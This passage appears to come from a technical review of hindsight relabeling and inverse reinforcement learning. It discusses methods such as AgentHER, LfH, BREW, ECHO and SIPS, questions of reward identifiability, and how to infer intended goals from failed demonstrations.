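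The omission matters more for sentences than for HER's final-state goals, because many sentences are true of a trajectory but only one final-state goal fits it. If a trajectory earns 0 for fulfilling a request and −∞ otherwise, all the true sentences have the same return, and only Z and the prior can distinguish them.

Suppose an agent in an online shop could produce 1,000 equally likely trajectories. "Search for something" describes 500 of them, and "find the cheapest blue kettle with free delivery" describes five. If the recorded trajectory fulfills both requests, the verifier accepts both. Under the maximum-entropy model, an agent pursuing the first request would produce this trajectory with probability 1/500, and an agent pursuing the second with probability 1/5. With equal priors, the kettle request is 100 times as likely as the search request.

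The verifier also doesn't penalize wasted effort. Ding describes an agent that searches seven suppliers and finds one just above the price limit, and calls this a complete and correct comparison. That is right if the new request is to compare all seven. But the trajectory also satisfies "find the first supplier's price", which needs only one of the seven searches. Suppose each search has a reward of −1, so the trajectory's return is −7 on both requests. The best possible return is −7 for the comparison and −1 for the single price. If log Z is roughly the best return, inverse RL makes the comparison e⁶, or about 400, times as likely as the single price. Supervised fine-tuning on the single-price label would teach the agent to make six unnecessary searches.

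AgentHER's only direct protection against easy requests is the instruction to match the original request's complexity. The second model can't check this because it is given only the new request and the trajectory. In another of Ding's examples, the user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with vegan menus that was open after 9 p.m. on Sundays. The new request is for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, along with its rating and opening hours. The judges' explanation is that the missing conditions are "satisfied vacuously". The 97 percent accuracy figure doesn't measure difficulty either, because the annotators didn't see the original requests.

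Some evidence suggests that the new requests are not all trivial. They covered 14 of 18 task types, compared with 11 for the original successes, and training on them improved performance on ordinary test tasks. But varied requests can still be easy, and Ding didn't measure how much shorter the trajectories could have been.

### Relabeling a robot's failures during training

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, relabel failures while a robot is still learning. Their policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. They train it with an RL algorithm called GRPO, in which the robot attempts the same instruction several times and each attempt i gets the score

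A_i = (R_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes actions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. When every attempt fails, all the scores are zero and the policy learns nothing. This happens often on hard tasks. Learning from Hindsight (LfH) therefore adds a second set of scores:

1. The robot attempts the commanded instruction eight times.
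2. If the average reward is below 0.8, LfH draws one of the failed attempts at random.
3. A vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, receives the video and a list of objects in the scene. It writes an instruction for what the robot did, or answers "Nothing" if the robot touched no object.
4. The same model grades all eight attempts on the new instruction. The reward is 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if the model is unsure.
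5. The policy trains on the attempts under both instructions.

A robot told to put a green container in a bowl may put a roll of tape there instead. The attempt then counts as a success at "put the tape in the bowl", which involves part of the skill the original task requires.

GRPO normally learns from recent attempts at the same instruction, so LfH has to correct for the change from ψ to ψ′. It weights each action by

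π(a | s, ψ′) / π_old(a | s, ψ)

where π_old is the policy that collected the data. An exact correction would multiply these ratios over all earlier steps as well, but the product had a median of about 2 × 10⁻¹², which leaves almost nothing to learn from. Using only the current step's ratio introduces some bias but keeps training stable. The exact version did worse than GRPO without relabeling.

In simulation, LfH matched GRPO's best performance after about six training steps, compared with about 30 for GRPO alone, averaged over four sets of ten tasks with four seeds. On a real robot arm, LfH raised success on the green-container task from 0 to 56 percent within 160 attempts, while GRPO reached 22 percent. Each method had only one training run on the real robot, so the size of that gap is uncertain. LfH saves robot attempts rather than computation, since the vision-language model added about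 two and a half minutes per training step in simulation on eight high-end GPUs.

Further tests show that the sentence itself matters. Neither rewording the original instruction nor using random rewards helped much. On a task where the robot had to close a microwave, LfH reached 94 percent success, but success fell to zero when the researchers shuffled the new instructions among groups and left the rewards unchanged. Random labels did much better in the 2020 experiments, but those experiments recomputed the rewards, while the shuffled instructions kept rewards that were false for them.

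Xu and colleagues also adapted HIR, which imitates relabeled trajectories. After 20 training steps on one set of tasks, it succeeded 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.8 percent for GRPO and 29.1 percent for LfH. The true sentences were evidently more useful as tasks for RL than as labels for trajectories to imitate.

LfH has something close to a partition function, although it presents the scores as an ordinary part of GRPO. Suppose the new instruction is "touch an object". If all eight attempts fulfill it, every reward is 1 and every score is zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. If seven fulfill it, each success scores about 0.4. If only one does, that attempt scores about 2.6. An instruction that most attempts fulfill therefore has little effect on training. As in AIR, however, the scores are relative to the agent's own behavior, so a rare accident can score high even if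 the task is easy for a competent robot.

LfH doesn't measure efficiency, because its grading prompt bases the reward on whether the last frame shows the required result. A robot that knocks the tape around the table before dropping it in the bowl gets the same reward as one that puts it there directly. Vague labels are also a risk, since the prompt specifies short, generic object names, and Xu and colleagues list overly generic instructions among the method's limitations.

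### Attempting the new task, or rewriting the trajectory

In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) have an agent attempt the new task to find out whether it is easy, instead of keeping the old trajectory as its solution. Their system, BREW, turns trajectories into a library of written advice that the agent consults during later tasks, without retraining the agent's language model.

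BREW samples equal numbers of successes and failures, and a language model writes a new task to fit each failure. The agent attempts this task, and a grader marks the result. Kirtania and colleagues report that about half of the failures become successes this way and that the share of successes in the data rises from 50 to roughly 66 percent. These figures are not quite consistent, because turning half of the failures into successes would raise the share to 75 percent if the new attempts replaced the old ones and leave it at 50 percent if BREW kept both.

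The table gives success rates in percent on three benchmarks, which cover general computer use, customer service and spreadsheets.

| Benchmark | No library | Library without relabeling | Library with relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, agent using o3 | 53.3 | 56.8 | 61.7 |
| OSWorld, agent using GPT-5.2 | 63.0 | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| τ²-Bench | 56.6 | 59.1 | 62.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 44.3 | 46.8 | 48.5 |

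Relabeling helped in every case. Kirtania and colleagues argue that the same behavior teaches the agent what to avoid if it fails the task it's labeled with, and what to do if it succeeds. But relabeling also gives BREW about ten more attempts to learn from on OSWorld, where it otherwise has only 20. Without a comparison that adds ten attempts at ordinary tasks instead, it's hard to know how much the new sentences contribute.

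In a fresh attempt, unlike an old trajectory, the agent knows the new task from the start, so it can leave out steps that served only the old one. The agent's success rate also gives some indication of difficulty, much as the value estimate V(s₀, ψ) does in Advantage relabeling. Since about half of the new attempts fail, the rewritten tasks can't all be trivial. However, BREW makes only one attempt at each task and doesn't use the result to reject easy ones. The approach also needs an environment where the agent can try again and a way to grade a task that no one has used before.

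*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, a method that edits the trajectory itself. ECHO uses a language model to propose goals the agent could have reached, given what it saw, and to write a short plan for each. It stores these plans for later attempts. In one example, an agent fails to pick up a grey key but passes a grey star, so ECHO writes a plan for picking up the star. HER couldn't assign this goal because the agent never picked up the star. HIPI-RL can also choose a goal that the recorded path didn't reach, but it leaves the recorded steps unchanged.

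A rewritten trajectory may describe something impossible, because it no longer records what happened. Hu and colleagues gave 40 of the plans to an agent in a small gridworld, and it reached the goal with 34 of them. Two of the six failures were caused by impossible steps, and the other four by the agent not following the plan. ECHO's average reward in this gridworld was 80 percent higher than that of an agent without memory. In a second environment, where the agent had to question simulated colleagues, ECHO saved about 1.6 messages per question but was less accurate than Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes general notes on its mistakes.

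ECHO is the only one of these methods that explicitly favors efficiency. When it has two plans for the same goal, it keeps the shorter one. Length here means the length of the text, not the number of actions, so a vague plan could replace a better, more detailed one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an early plan could be too short to be useful, but say this is very rare because the model doesn't have to propose a goal. The rule doesn't explain most of ECHO's success in the gridworld. A rival method that stores plans only from successful attempts improved slightly when the same rule was added, but remained well behind ECHO.

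### How specific should the sentence be?

A prompt can forbid easy tasks. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) does this in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Its prompt bans words such as "move" and "explore" and requires every instruction to mention an object or creature. These rules exclude tasks that almost any trajectory would fulfill, which is part of what a partition function would do. But whoever writes the prompt has to guess in advance which tasks are too easy. The prompt's own sample answer includes "Prepare to collect stone", which could describe much of the early game.

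*See Less, Specify More* (2026) keeps the original task for each robot recording and adds detail to the instruction. A vision-language model describes how the robot carried out the instruction, such as the direction from which it approached an object or how it avoided an obstacle. The policy receives this description along with the original instruction. In PointReacher, a path that detours around an obstacle is a poor example of "go to the goal", but it would be a good example if the label were "go to the goal by curving around the obstacle".

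A sentence can describe a trajectory in too much detail. Any trajectory looks optimal for a sentence that lists its every movement, because no other trajectory fulfills that sentence. The sentence's partition function is as small as possible, and only the prior in the inverse RL formula lowers its probability, since hardly anyone would make such a request. Choosing a useful sentence therefore requires favoring tasks that few trajectories fulfill but that people might want done.

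A language-model agent could supply the first preference through its own probabilities. Under any request, the probabilities of all possible trajectories add up to one, so a vague request spreads them over many trajectories. HIR already uses such probabilities in training, through a term in its objective that makes each answer more probable under its own question and instruction than under the others in the batch. The last stage of AgentHER similarly compares a trajectory's probability under the new and original requests, and leaving this out lowered the 7B model's success rate on WebArena by 2.5 points.

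Both methods make this comparison only after choosing the new instruction. One could also use it to choose the instruction, though none of these papers tests this. One would write several sentences that are true of the trajectory and keep the one under which the agent would be most likely to produce that trajectory, with some allowance for how natural each request is. This would bring relabeling with sentences much closer to inverse RL, but the agent would already need to understand the requests fairly well.

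## Which reward functions does a trajectory give evidence for?

Many reward functions can explain the same trajectory, which is an old problem in inverse RL. Even if we knew exactly what an agent would do in every situation, we usually couldn't work out its reward function. A relabeling method often has only one trajectory to label, but it can always produce a label because it also uses a family of reward functions that somebody wrote down, a prior over that family, and other trajectories for comparison.

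### Rewards that behavior can't tell apart

If a reward function gives the same reward at every step and all episodes have the same length, every trajectory has the same return and is therefore optimal. This is the simplest case of what Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call degeneracy, where a large set of reward functions makes the observed behavior optimal. They suggest choosing a reward function that separates the observed policy from worse policies as sharply as possible. Max-margin inverse RL, which AIR approximates, is designed to do the same.

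The maximum-entropy model handles constant rewards better. Under a constant reward, an agent has nothing to gain and acts at random, so any particular trajectory is improbable. The trajectory is far more probable under a reward function that gives it much more reward than most other trajectories.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the best behavior unchanged. In the maximum-entropy model, however, larger rewards make the agent choose the better action more consistently, so we can estimate the scale from repeated choices. If an agent picks action 1 over action 2 nine times out of ten, the best estimate is that action 1 is worth log 9, or about 2.2, more than action 2. We can't estimate the scale from a single choice of action 1, because the probability of that choice keeps rising as the difference in reward grows, and the best-fitting reward function is the one with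 the largest scale among the candidates. Li and colleagues avoid this problem for their two-legged runner by fixing the length of the weight vector, since only the ratios between the weights affect behavior.

A less obvious change is potential-based shaping. Designers often add rewards for progress to help an agent learn faster, but this can backfire. An agent learning to ride a bicycle toward a goal may discover that it can ride in a loop and collect the progress reward forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without changing the best policy. One gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

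r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without discounting. The added terms sum to zero around any loop, so an agent gains no reward from these terms by going in circles.

Here is an example with three states, A, B and C, and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent starts at A and can reach C only through B. The episode ends at C. The potential is 10 at B and zero elsewhere.

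| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait at B | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B back to A | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| B to C | 1 | −10 | −9 |

The best behavior under the new rewards is still to go to C, even though they seem to favor getting to B and staying away from C. Going directly to C earns 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, the same as under the original reward. Waiting at B forever earns 9 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = 0, and moving back and forth between A and B also earns 0. No one could therefore tell from watching an optimal agent which of the two reward functions it has.

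Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the reward function, except positive rescaling, can make the optimal policy suboptimal in some environment.

The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. If the example stops after 20 steps, waiting at B earns 1.2 under the new reward, which is more than the 0.9 for going to C. The added terms no longer cancel because the potential of B still counts toward the total when time runs out. Generalized Hindsight scores recorded episodes of fixed length, so it could rank trajectories differently for two tasks that would be equivalent in an endless episode.

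### What a complete policy reveals

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what remains unknown when an agent follows a maximum-entropy policy and we know that policy in every state. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward function

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′))

produces the policy π. Here λ is the weight on the bonus for randomness, and the average is over the possible next states. The chosen v(s) also turns out to be the value of each state under this reward function. The terms with v are a shaping term with Φ = −v, so all the reward functions that fit the policy are shaped versions of one another, at least on average over next states.

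A policy does not fully determine the rewards behind it. A gridworld with 100 cells and four actions has 400 rewards, one for each action in each cell. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, three per cell, because the four probabilities in each cell must add up to one. The other 100 numbers, which are the values of the cells, remain undetermined. The basic difficulty is that an agent may go to a cell because it is rewarded there or because the cell is on the way to something else.

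Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same reward function usually reveals that function up to a constant if the agents have different discount factors or act in environments with different dynamics. The differences have to be large enough for the agents' actions to separate immediate from future rewards. In the three-state example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would still go to C under the original reward. Under the new reward, it would wait at B forever, because waiting would earn 8 and going to C would earn 4.5.

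Relabeling can't easily use this result, because the variation that would help to identify the reward is usually missing. Relabeled data is valid only if all tasks share the same dynamics, and agents normally train with a single discount factor.

Episodes of fixed length offer another way to identify the reward function. As the end approaches, an agent has less reason to prepare for the future, so its behavior reveals more about immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues show that this can be enough to determine a reward function that doesn't change over time, again up to a constant. For example, it is enough if the dynamics are deterministic, the agent can stay in its starting state, it can reach every other state within d steps, and the episode lasts at least d + 1 steps. But this requires knowing how the policy changes over the episode, which takes many episodes to learn. The policies in PointReacher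 observe only the point's position, so they can't adapt to the time remaining.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a perfectly optimal agent's behaviour reveals less about its reward function than a noisy agent's. In the three-state example, adding a penalty of 50 for waiting at A wouldn't affect an optimal agent, which never waits there, but a noisy agent would wait there less often. If we see only an optimal agent's trajectories, the rewards in places it never visits could be anything that doesn't make those places worth visiting.

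Skalse and colleagues also allow the reward to depend on the next state, which creates another ambiguity when the dynamics are random. In the lottery from the section on luck, the gamble gave 10 with probability 0.1. An agent that maximizes its average return would act the same under a second reward function that always gave 1 for gambling. But if the chance of winning rose to 0.5, the gamble would be worth 5 under the first reward function and still 1 under the second. Since the safe action gives 3, the agent should now gamble under the first but not the second. They prove that a reward function learned under one set of dynamics may therefore be useless under another.

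Comparisons can reveal more about the reward function than behavior can. If a person repeatedly compares short pieces of behavior and makes mistakes more often when the two returns are close, the error rates determine the reward of every possible step, given unlimited data. Comparisons without errors reveal less because they show only which piece is better, not by how much.

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in practice. This helps with relabeling, which doesn't depend on why the agent did something. A trajectory that is near-optimal for two tasks is a good example of both, so either label is useful. Problems arise when someone treats the label as the agent's actual purpose, or when the label depends on details for which the trajectory gives little evidence.

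### The family and the prior

The theorems above concern complete policies, or enough trajectories to reconstruct one. Skalse and colleagues leave for future work the question of how much one can learn from a small dataset. A single PointReacher trajectory contains 20 actions, which aren't enough to tell how the agent would act in other states or whether it would act the same way again.

Relabeling considers only a hand-written family of reward functions, which makes the problem manageable. PointReacher tasks differ in only six numbers, so a shaped reward like the one in the three-state example is never considered. The designer's choices also limit which rewards can explain a trajectory. Li and colleagues restrict the runner's weights so that no task rewards it for wasting energy or keeping its body low, because they find such behavior unimpressive. A trajectory in which the runner thrashes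 on the ground will therefore get some other label, even if one of the excluded tasks would fit it best.

PointReacher has a similar restriction. The square extends a distance of 1 from the center in each direction, but all goals and obstacles lie within 0.3 of the center, where the point starts. Suppose the point moves to a corner and stays there. A person would probably conclude that the agent was trying to reach the corner, but no task in the family has a goal there. The best label would be a task with most of its weight on an obstacle, since the obstacle term keeps improving as the point gets farther away. The trajectory is a good example of this task, but the label would be a poor guess about what the agent was trying to do.

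Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the user of HIPI has to specify the reward family by hand, and that the agent won't learn tasks the family omits. They argue that using a broader family is easy, because HIPI's computation doesn't grow with the number of tasks. They also expect HIPI to work better with a broader family, since each trajectory is then more likely to be optimal for some task.

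This is only partly convincing. HIPI chooses only from the tasks in the current batch, so as the family grows, the batch becomes less likely to contain a task that fits. A broader family also brings back the ambiguity. In the extreme case, every trajectory has a reward function in the family that gives reward only for reproducing it exactly, which is as unhelpful a label as a sentence that lists every movement.

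A prior can make some tasks in the family more likely than others. Suppose a trajectory's score in HIPI, R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ), is 2 higher on task ψ₂ than on task ψ₁, but the agent has to perform ψ₁ nine times as often. The score makes ψ₂ about 7.4 times as likely, and the prior makes ψ₁ nine times as likely, so HIPI assigns the trajectory to ψ₁ with probability 0.55. In Generalized Hindsight, the prior affects only which tasks are among the 100 candidates. If both tasks are candidates, it picks the one with the higher score, even if that task is rarer.

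Both methods take the prior from the tasks the agent has to perform. That makes sense for training, but it is questionable when the trajectory comes from someone else, who may want different things.

### What else could the agent have done?

Whether a trajectory is good for a task depends on the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about the alternatives a person had. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

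Their model of the person resembles the maximum-entropy model. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c | ψ) = exp(β R_ψ(c)) / Σ exp(β R_ψ(c′)), with the sum over all available options c′

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The sum is a partition function that covers only the person's options, so a wrong list of options leads to a wrong partition function.

Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of error in simple gridworlds where a simulated person demonstrated a route. The reward depended on contact with lava, reaching a goal and the number of steps. The person picked the best route from a limited set, and the robot interpreted this choice using a different set. The table gives the average regret, which is the return the robot lost by not knowing the person's actual options. A negative number means the robot did better with the wrong set.

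| Options in the robot's assumed set | Could the person choose the best route in either set? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some real options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra options added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, others added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra options added | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, others added | No | 2.06 |

Most errors did little harm. The median regret was zero in every row because the robot often still ended up with the same best route. But in the bottom row, the robot sometimes inferred the opposite of the true reward. Suppose the person can choose only between two long routes through lava and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot compares this route only with shorter ones that touch less lava, it will infer that the person likes both lava and long routes.

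In another gridworld, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, a plausible bias because people may take the word "goal" to mean the end. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This mistake alone reduced the robot's return by 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that it is safer to assume too many options than too few. The evidence for this is limited, because each row of the table averages only 24 cases with mostly random option sets, and a few extreme cases account for much of the 2.06. Still, their suggestion fits what one would expect for relabeling, where AIR's store or HIPI's batch may lack the very trajectories that would show a given trajectory to be poor.

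### The obstacle inside the curve

The curved path in PointReacher depends on all three inputs. AIR placed the obstacle inside the curve, and Li and colleagues explain that the curved path would be better than a straight one only if the obstacle were there. Their explanation is roughly right, but simpler than what the reward formula implies.

The path from the first section detours around an obstacle at (0.15, 0), going from (0, 0) through (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1) to a goal at (0.3, 0). The table gives the undiscounted returns of this detour and two other trajectories under the obstacle-heavy weights from the first section and under a more balanced set.

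| Weights on goal, energy, obstacle | Straight to the goal | Detour to the goal | Run to a far corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31, 0.31, 0.90 (obstacle-heavy) | −16.96 | −16.63 | −0.56 |
| 0.75, 0.12, 0.65 (balanced) | 5.90 | 5.97 | −0.26 |

With the obstacle-heavy weights, the detour is better than the straight route, but both are far worse than abandoning the goal and moving away from the obstacle. With the balanced weights, it is worth staying at the goal, and the detour is the best of the three. If AIR's store contains only the straight route, the detour gets a perfect score on both tasks. Adding one trajectory that goes to the corner rules out the obstacle-heavy task.

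If the store has no straight route to the goal either, AIR has no basis for inferring an obstacle. The detour may then be the best stored route to the goal, so it would also get a perfect score on tasks where the obstacle is irrelevant.

The bend suggests that the obstacle is closer to the straight route than to the path the point took, but the obstacle doesn't have to be inside the curve. With the balanced weights, moving it to (0.15, −0.1), on the other side of the straight line, increases the detour's lead over the straight route from 0.07 to 0.22. An obstacle at (0.15, 0.05), in the middle of the bend, is equally close to both routes and makes the straight one better. Many positions are closer to the straight route than to the path taken, and AIR's answer depends on which of them are among the candidates.

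The evidence is also weak, because under the maximum-entropy model a lead of 0.07 makes the detour only about 7 percent more likely than the straight route. AIR does not account for the size of the lead, so it would give the detour full credit even for a lead of 0.001.

To infer an obstacle from the bend, we have to assume that the point could have gone straight, that the bend was deliberate, and that avoiding an obstacle was the only reason for it. The last assumption holds because no PointReacher task rewards the point for passing through a particular place on the way. The second is doubtful during training, when the policy is still poor and SAC adds randomness to its actions. An accidental detour is still useful for relabeling when it shows the agent how to avoid an obstacle, but it is not evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

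### How well do the labels recover the task?

Li and colleagues tested AIR and Advantage relabeling with a trained PointReacher policy. AIR's labels were close to the commanded energy weights but somewhat noisy, while Advantage relabeling had trouble only with large energy weights.

AIR stores only ten trajectories, which must cause part of its noise. Goals are spread evenly over a disk with a radius of 0.3, so a random goal has about a 7 percent chance of being within 0.08 of a given spot well inside the disk. The chance that none of the ten stored trajectories had a goal that close is therefore nearly even, and AIR may then have no straight route for comparison.

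Li and colleagues suggest that Advantage relabeling fails at large energy weights because the value estimates aren't precise enough to distinguish these tasks. The constraint on the weights supports this explanation. The squares of the three weights sum to one, so an energy weight of 0.98 leaves at most 0.2 for the goal or the obstacle. Returns on such tasks are small and differ little, so a small error in the value estimate can change the label.

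The published comparison covers only the energy weight. The goal and the obstacle also varied from task to task, but the plots don't show how well the rules recovered them. A rule could do well on this test and still put the obstacle in the wrong place. The goal should be easy to recover from a trajectory that ends there, but the obstacle's position is much harder to infer, so the most useful missing result is how accurately the rules recover that position.

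All the trajectories came from a trained policy, so the test shows only that AIR and Advantage relabeling can partly recover a competent agent's task when the true reward function belongs to a known family.

HIPI has no comparable test of individual labels. When its inference failed, it assigned nearly uniform random labels, which Eysenbach and colleagues consider fairly harmless. That is reasonable if the labels serve only to train an agent, but a uniform distribution provides no information about the task behind a trajectory. A worse failure can occur if the comparison set lacks the relevant alternatives, as in the lava example. The method may then assign a high probability to the wrong task, and a reader can't detect the error from the probabilities alone.

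## What task does a failed demonstration show?

When an agent fails at one task, a relabeling method searches for another task that the agent did well, which is a good way to get practice data. But when a person fails at something, an observer usually wants to know what the person was trying to do, and a method that searches for a task the person did well can easily get this wrong.

### Commanded, inferred and intended tasks

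In the box-pushing example, the commanded task was to push the box to spot A, and the inferred task was to push it to spot B, where it ended up. The relabeled copy is valid practice for B whatever the original command was, so relabeling doesn't require assuming that B was the goal.

A person's demonstration also has an intended task, which is what the person was trying to do. If someone asked for the demonstration, what they asked for is the commanded task, and a cooperative person will normally intend to do it. Recordings of everyday behavior have no commanded task, so an observer has to infer the intended task from the behavior.

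Inverse RL usually infers the task by assuming that the behavior was close to optimal. If the person succeeded, the assumption is roughly right, and the inferred task can match the intended one, though even perfect behavior leaves some ambiguity. If the person failed, the assumption can lead inverse RL to infer a task that fits what happened rather than what the person wanted.

### The cup at the table edge

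Suppose a person tries to put a cup on a shelf, but the cup ends up at the edge of the table below. A robot sees only where the cup ended up. From experience, it knows that people want this cup on the shelf 90 percent of the time and at the table edge 10 percent of the time. It also knows that someone who wants the cup at the edge gets it there 90 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person wanted the shelf is

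0.9 × e / (0.9 × e + 0.1 × 0.9)

where e is the share of shelf attempts that end at the table edge.

| Share of shelf attempts that end at the edge | Probability that the person wanted the shelf |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.75 |

The observation and the prior are the same in every row, so the answer changes only with the model of error. HER's final-state rule corresponds to the top row because, under that rule, a shelf attempt can only end at the shelf.

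HIPI's maximum-entropy model allows for errors, but it assumes that people make fewer of them when the difference in reward is larger. Suppose the cup can end up only on the shelf or at the edge, and both are equally easy to reach. If the reward for the shelf is 4.6 higher than for the edge, the model predicts that someone who wants the shelf will miss 1 percent of the time. If it is only 0.85 higher, the model predicts 30 percent. A miss is therefore stronger evidence that someone didn't want the shelf if people who do want it want it badly. That is reasonable if people miss because they don't care much, but a short person may miss the shelf however much they care.

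Some errors should instead be modeled as part of the dynamics. If the cup slipped because it was wet, only the person's actions are evidence of the intended task, as with the losing gamble in the lottery.

Repeated failures are harder to interpret. Suppose the same person leaves the cup at the edge three times. If every shelf attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of ending there, the probability that the person was aiming for the shelf falls from 0.75 to 0.25. But if 30 percent of people are too short to reach the shelf and always leave the cup at the edge, three misses are as likely as one, and the probability rises slightly, to 0.79.

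The rest of the movement can help identify the task. Suppose the person's hand rises to shelf height before the cup comes down, which happens in 80 percent of failed shelf attempts but only 5 percent of the times someone puts the cup at the edge on purpose. The probability that the person was aiming for the shelf is then 0.62, even if only 1 percent of shelf attempts fail this way. The upward movement is evidence of another aim because it was useless for getting the cup to the edge.

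A recording of a failed attempt is a poor example of the intended task, even when the robot knows what the person wanted. If the robot stores the recording under "put the cup on the shelf" and clones the actions, it will learn to leave cups at the table edge. "Put the cup at the table edge" is therefore the better label for cloning, but the shelf label matters if the robot is deciding whether to help. An off-policy learner can use both labels because the recomputed rewards show that the attempt to reach the shelf failed.

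### Inferring goals from bad plans

People often fail because they don't plan far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, build this kind of error into their model of the person. They assume that the person acts as follows:

1. The person draws a random search budget, which limits how many states they can consider.
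2. They search for a route to the goal. They are more likely to explore states that seem to lie on a cheap route, but the search is partly random.
3. When the budget runs out, they carry out the partial plan they have found.
4. They plan again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The observer uses this model to infer a person's goal from their behavior, with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). SIPS keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As new behavior comes in, it extends plans that are too short and gives more weight to hypotheses that match what the person did. The total weight on each goal is its estimated probability.

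One of the test environments is a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key opens one door and then disappears. In one example, the agent uses its first key to get closer to the blue gem without first collecting the two other keys it needed, so it can no longer reach the gem. SIPS rules out the red gem when the agent walks past the door to it, and infers that the goal is the blue gem when the agent unlocks the first door on the way there.

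The agent in this example didn't get any gem, so if gems are the only source of reward, its return is zero for all three goals. Only the prior and the partition function would then differ between goals, so the trajectory version of HIPI's formula would favor whichever gem is hardest to get, regardless of where the agent went.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared SIPS with human judgment. Eight people watched ten trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed, and estimated the probability of each goal every six time steps. The correlation with their average estimates was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for Bayesian inverse RL, which assumed that the agent chose each action with some random noise. In one trajectory, the agent turned back to get a second key. The estimates from people and SIPS then shifted to a different goal, but those from Bayesian inverse RL did not, because under its model, an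 agent is fairly likely to undo its own moves by accident.

This was a small pilot study that measured agreement with people rather than accuracy, and the accuracy results are more mixed. The version of Bayesian inverse RL in the human comparison had an unrealistic advantage because it was given the complete trajectories in advance and used them to decide which states to compute values for. Three quarters of the way through a trajectory, it ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did in all four test environments. In the maze, for example, it was right 80 percent of the time and SIPS 74 percent. But SIPS had already reached 74 percent after a quarter of the trajectory, when Bayesian inverse RL was at 44 percent. Without the advance information, Bayesian inverse RL did no better than chance in the maze.

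SIPS also did fairly well with plans made by people. Five volunteers each produced 30 trajectories in two environments. Three quarters of the way through a trajectory, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent of the time in a puzzle where the goal was to spell one of five words with blocks. But SIPS can be much less accurate when its model of the planner is wrong. In the block puzzle, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 percent when simulated agents used a cruder estimate of the distance to the goal than SIPS assumed.

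The tests cover planning errors in environments where actions have predictable effects. A person who drops a cup may have had a perfect plan, so a model of limited foresight wouldn't explain that failure. The observer also needs a finite list of possible goals that includes the person's real one. Still, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that a system that helps people should understand how they fail to reach their goals and "not take that as evidence that those goals were never desired".

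### When someone marks the failures

Hearing the person say "that didn't work" would settle the cup example. The cup is at the edge, so the edge can't have been the intended task. With only two possible tasks, the intended one must have been the shelf, whether shelf attempts fail 1 percent or 30 percent of the time.

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, use such labels. Their method needs one set of successful demonstrations and another of failed ones. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether a robot is near a person or at its target. Ordinary maximum-entropy inverse RL adjusts the weights until its policy encounters each feature as often, on average, as the successful demonstrator did. The new method adds a second weight for each feature:

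failure weight = (feature's count under the current policy − its count in the failed demonstrations) / c

where c is a positive constant. Suppose the failed demonstrations spend an average of six steps near a person and the current policy spends two. With c = 10, the failure weight is −0.4, which discourages the policy from going near people. If both spent six steps there, the weight would be zero. The method starts with a large c, so that it learns mainly from the successes, and then reduces c to give the failures more influence.

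Failed demonstrations are useful because they visit states that experts avoid. In a simulated navigation task, ordinary inverse RL learned a flat reward around an obstacle because the successful demonstrations avoided it. A method that also used failed demonstrations learned a low reward at and around the obstacle. This method also worked when the failures resembled the successes in some ways, such as reaching the target but hitting the obstacle. It kept its advantage when the researchers increased the number of starting states for successful demonstrations from 5 to 2,000 and left the number for failures at 5.

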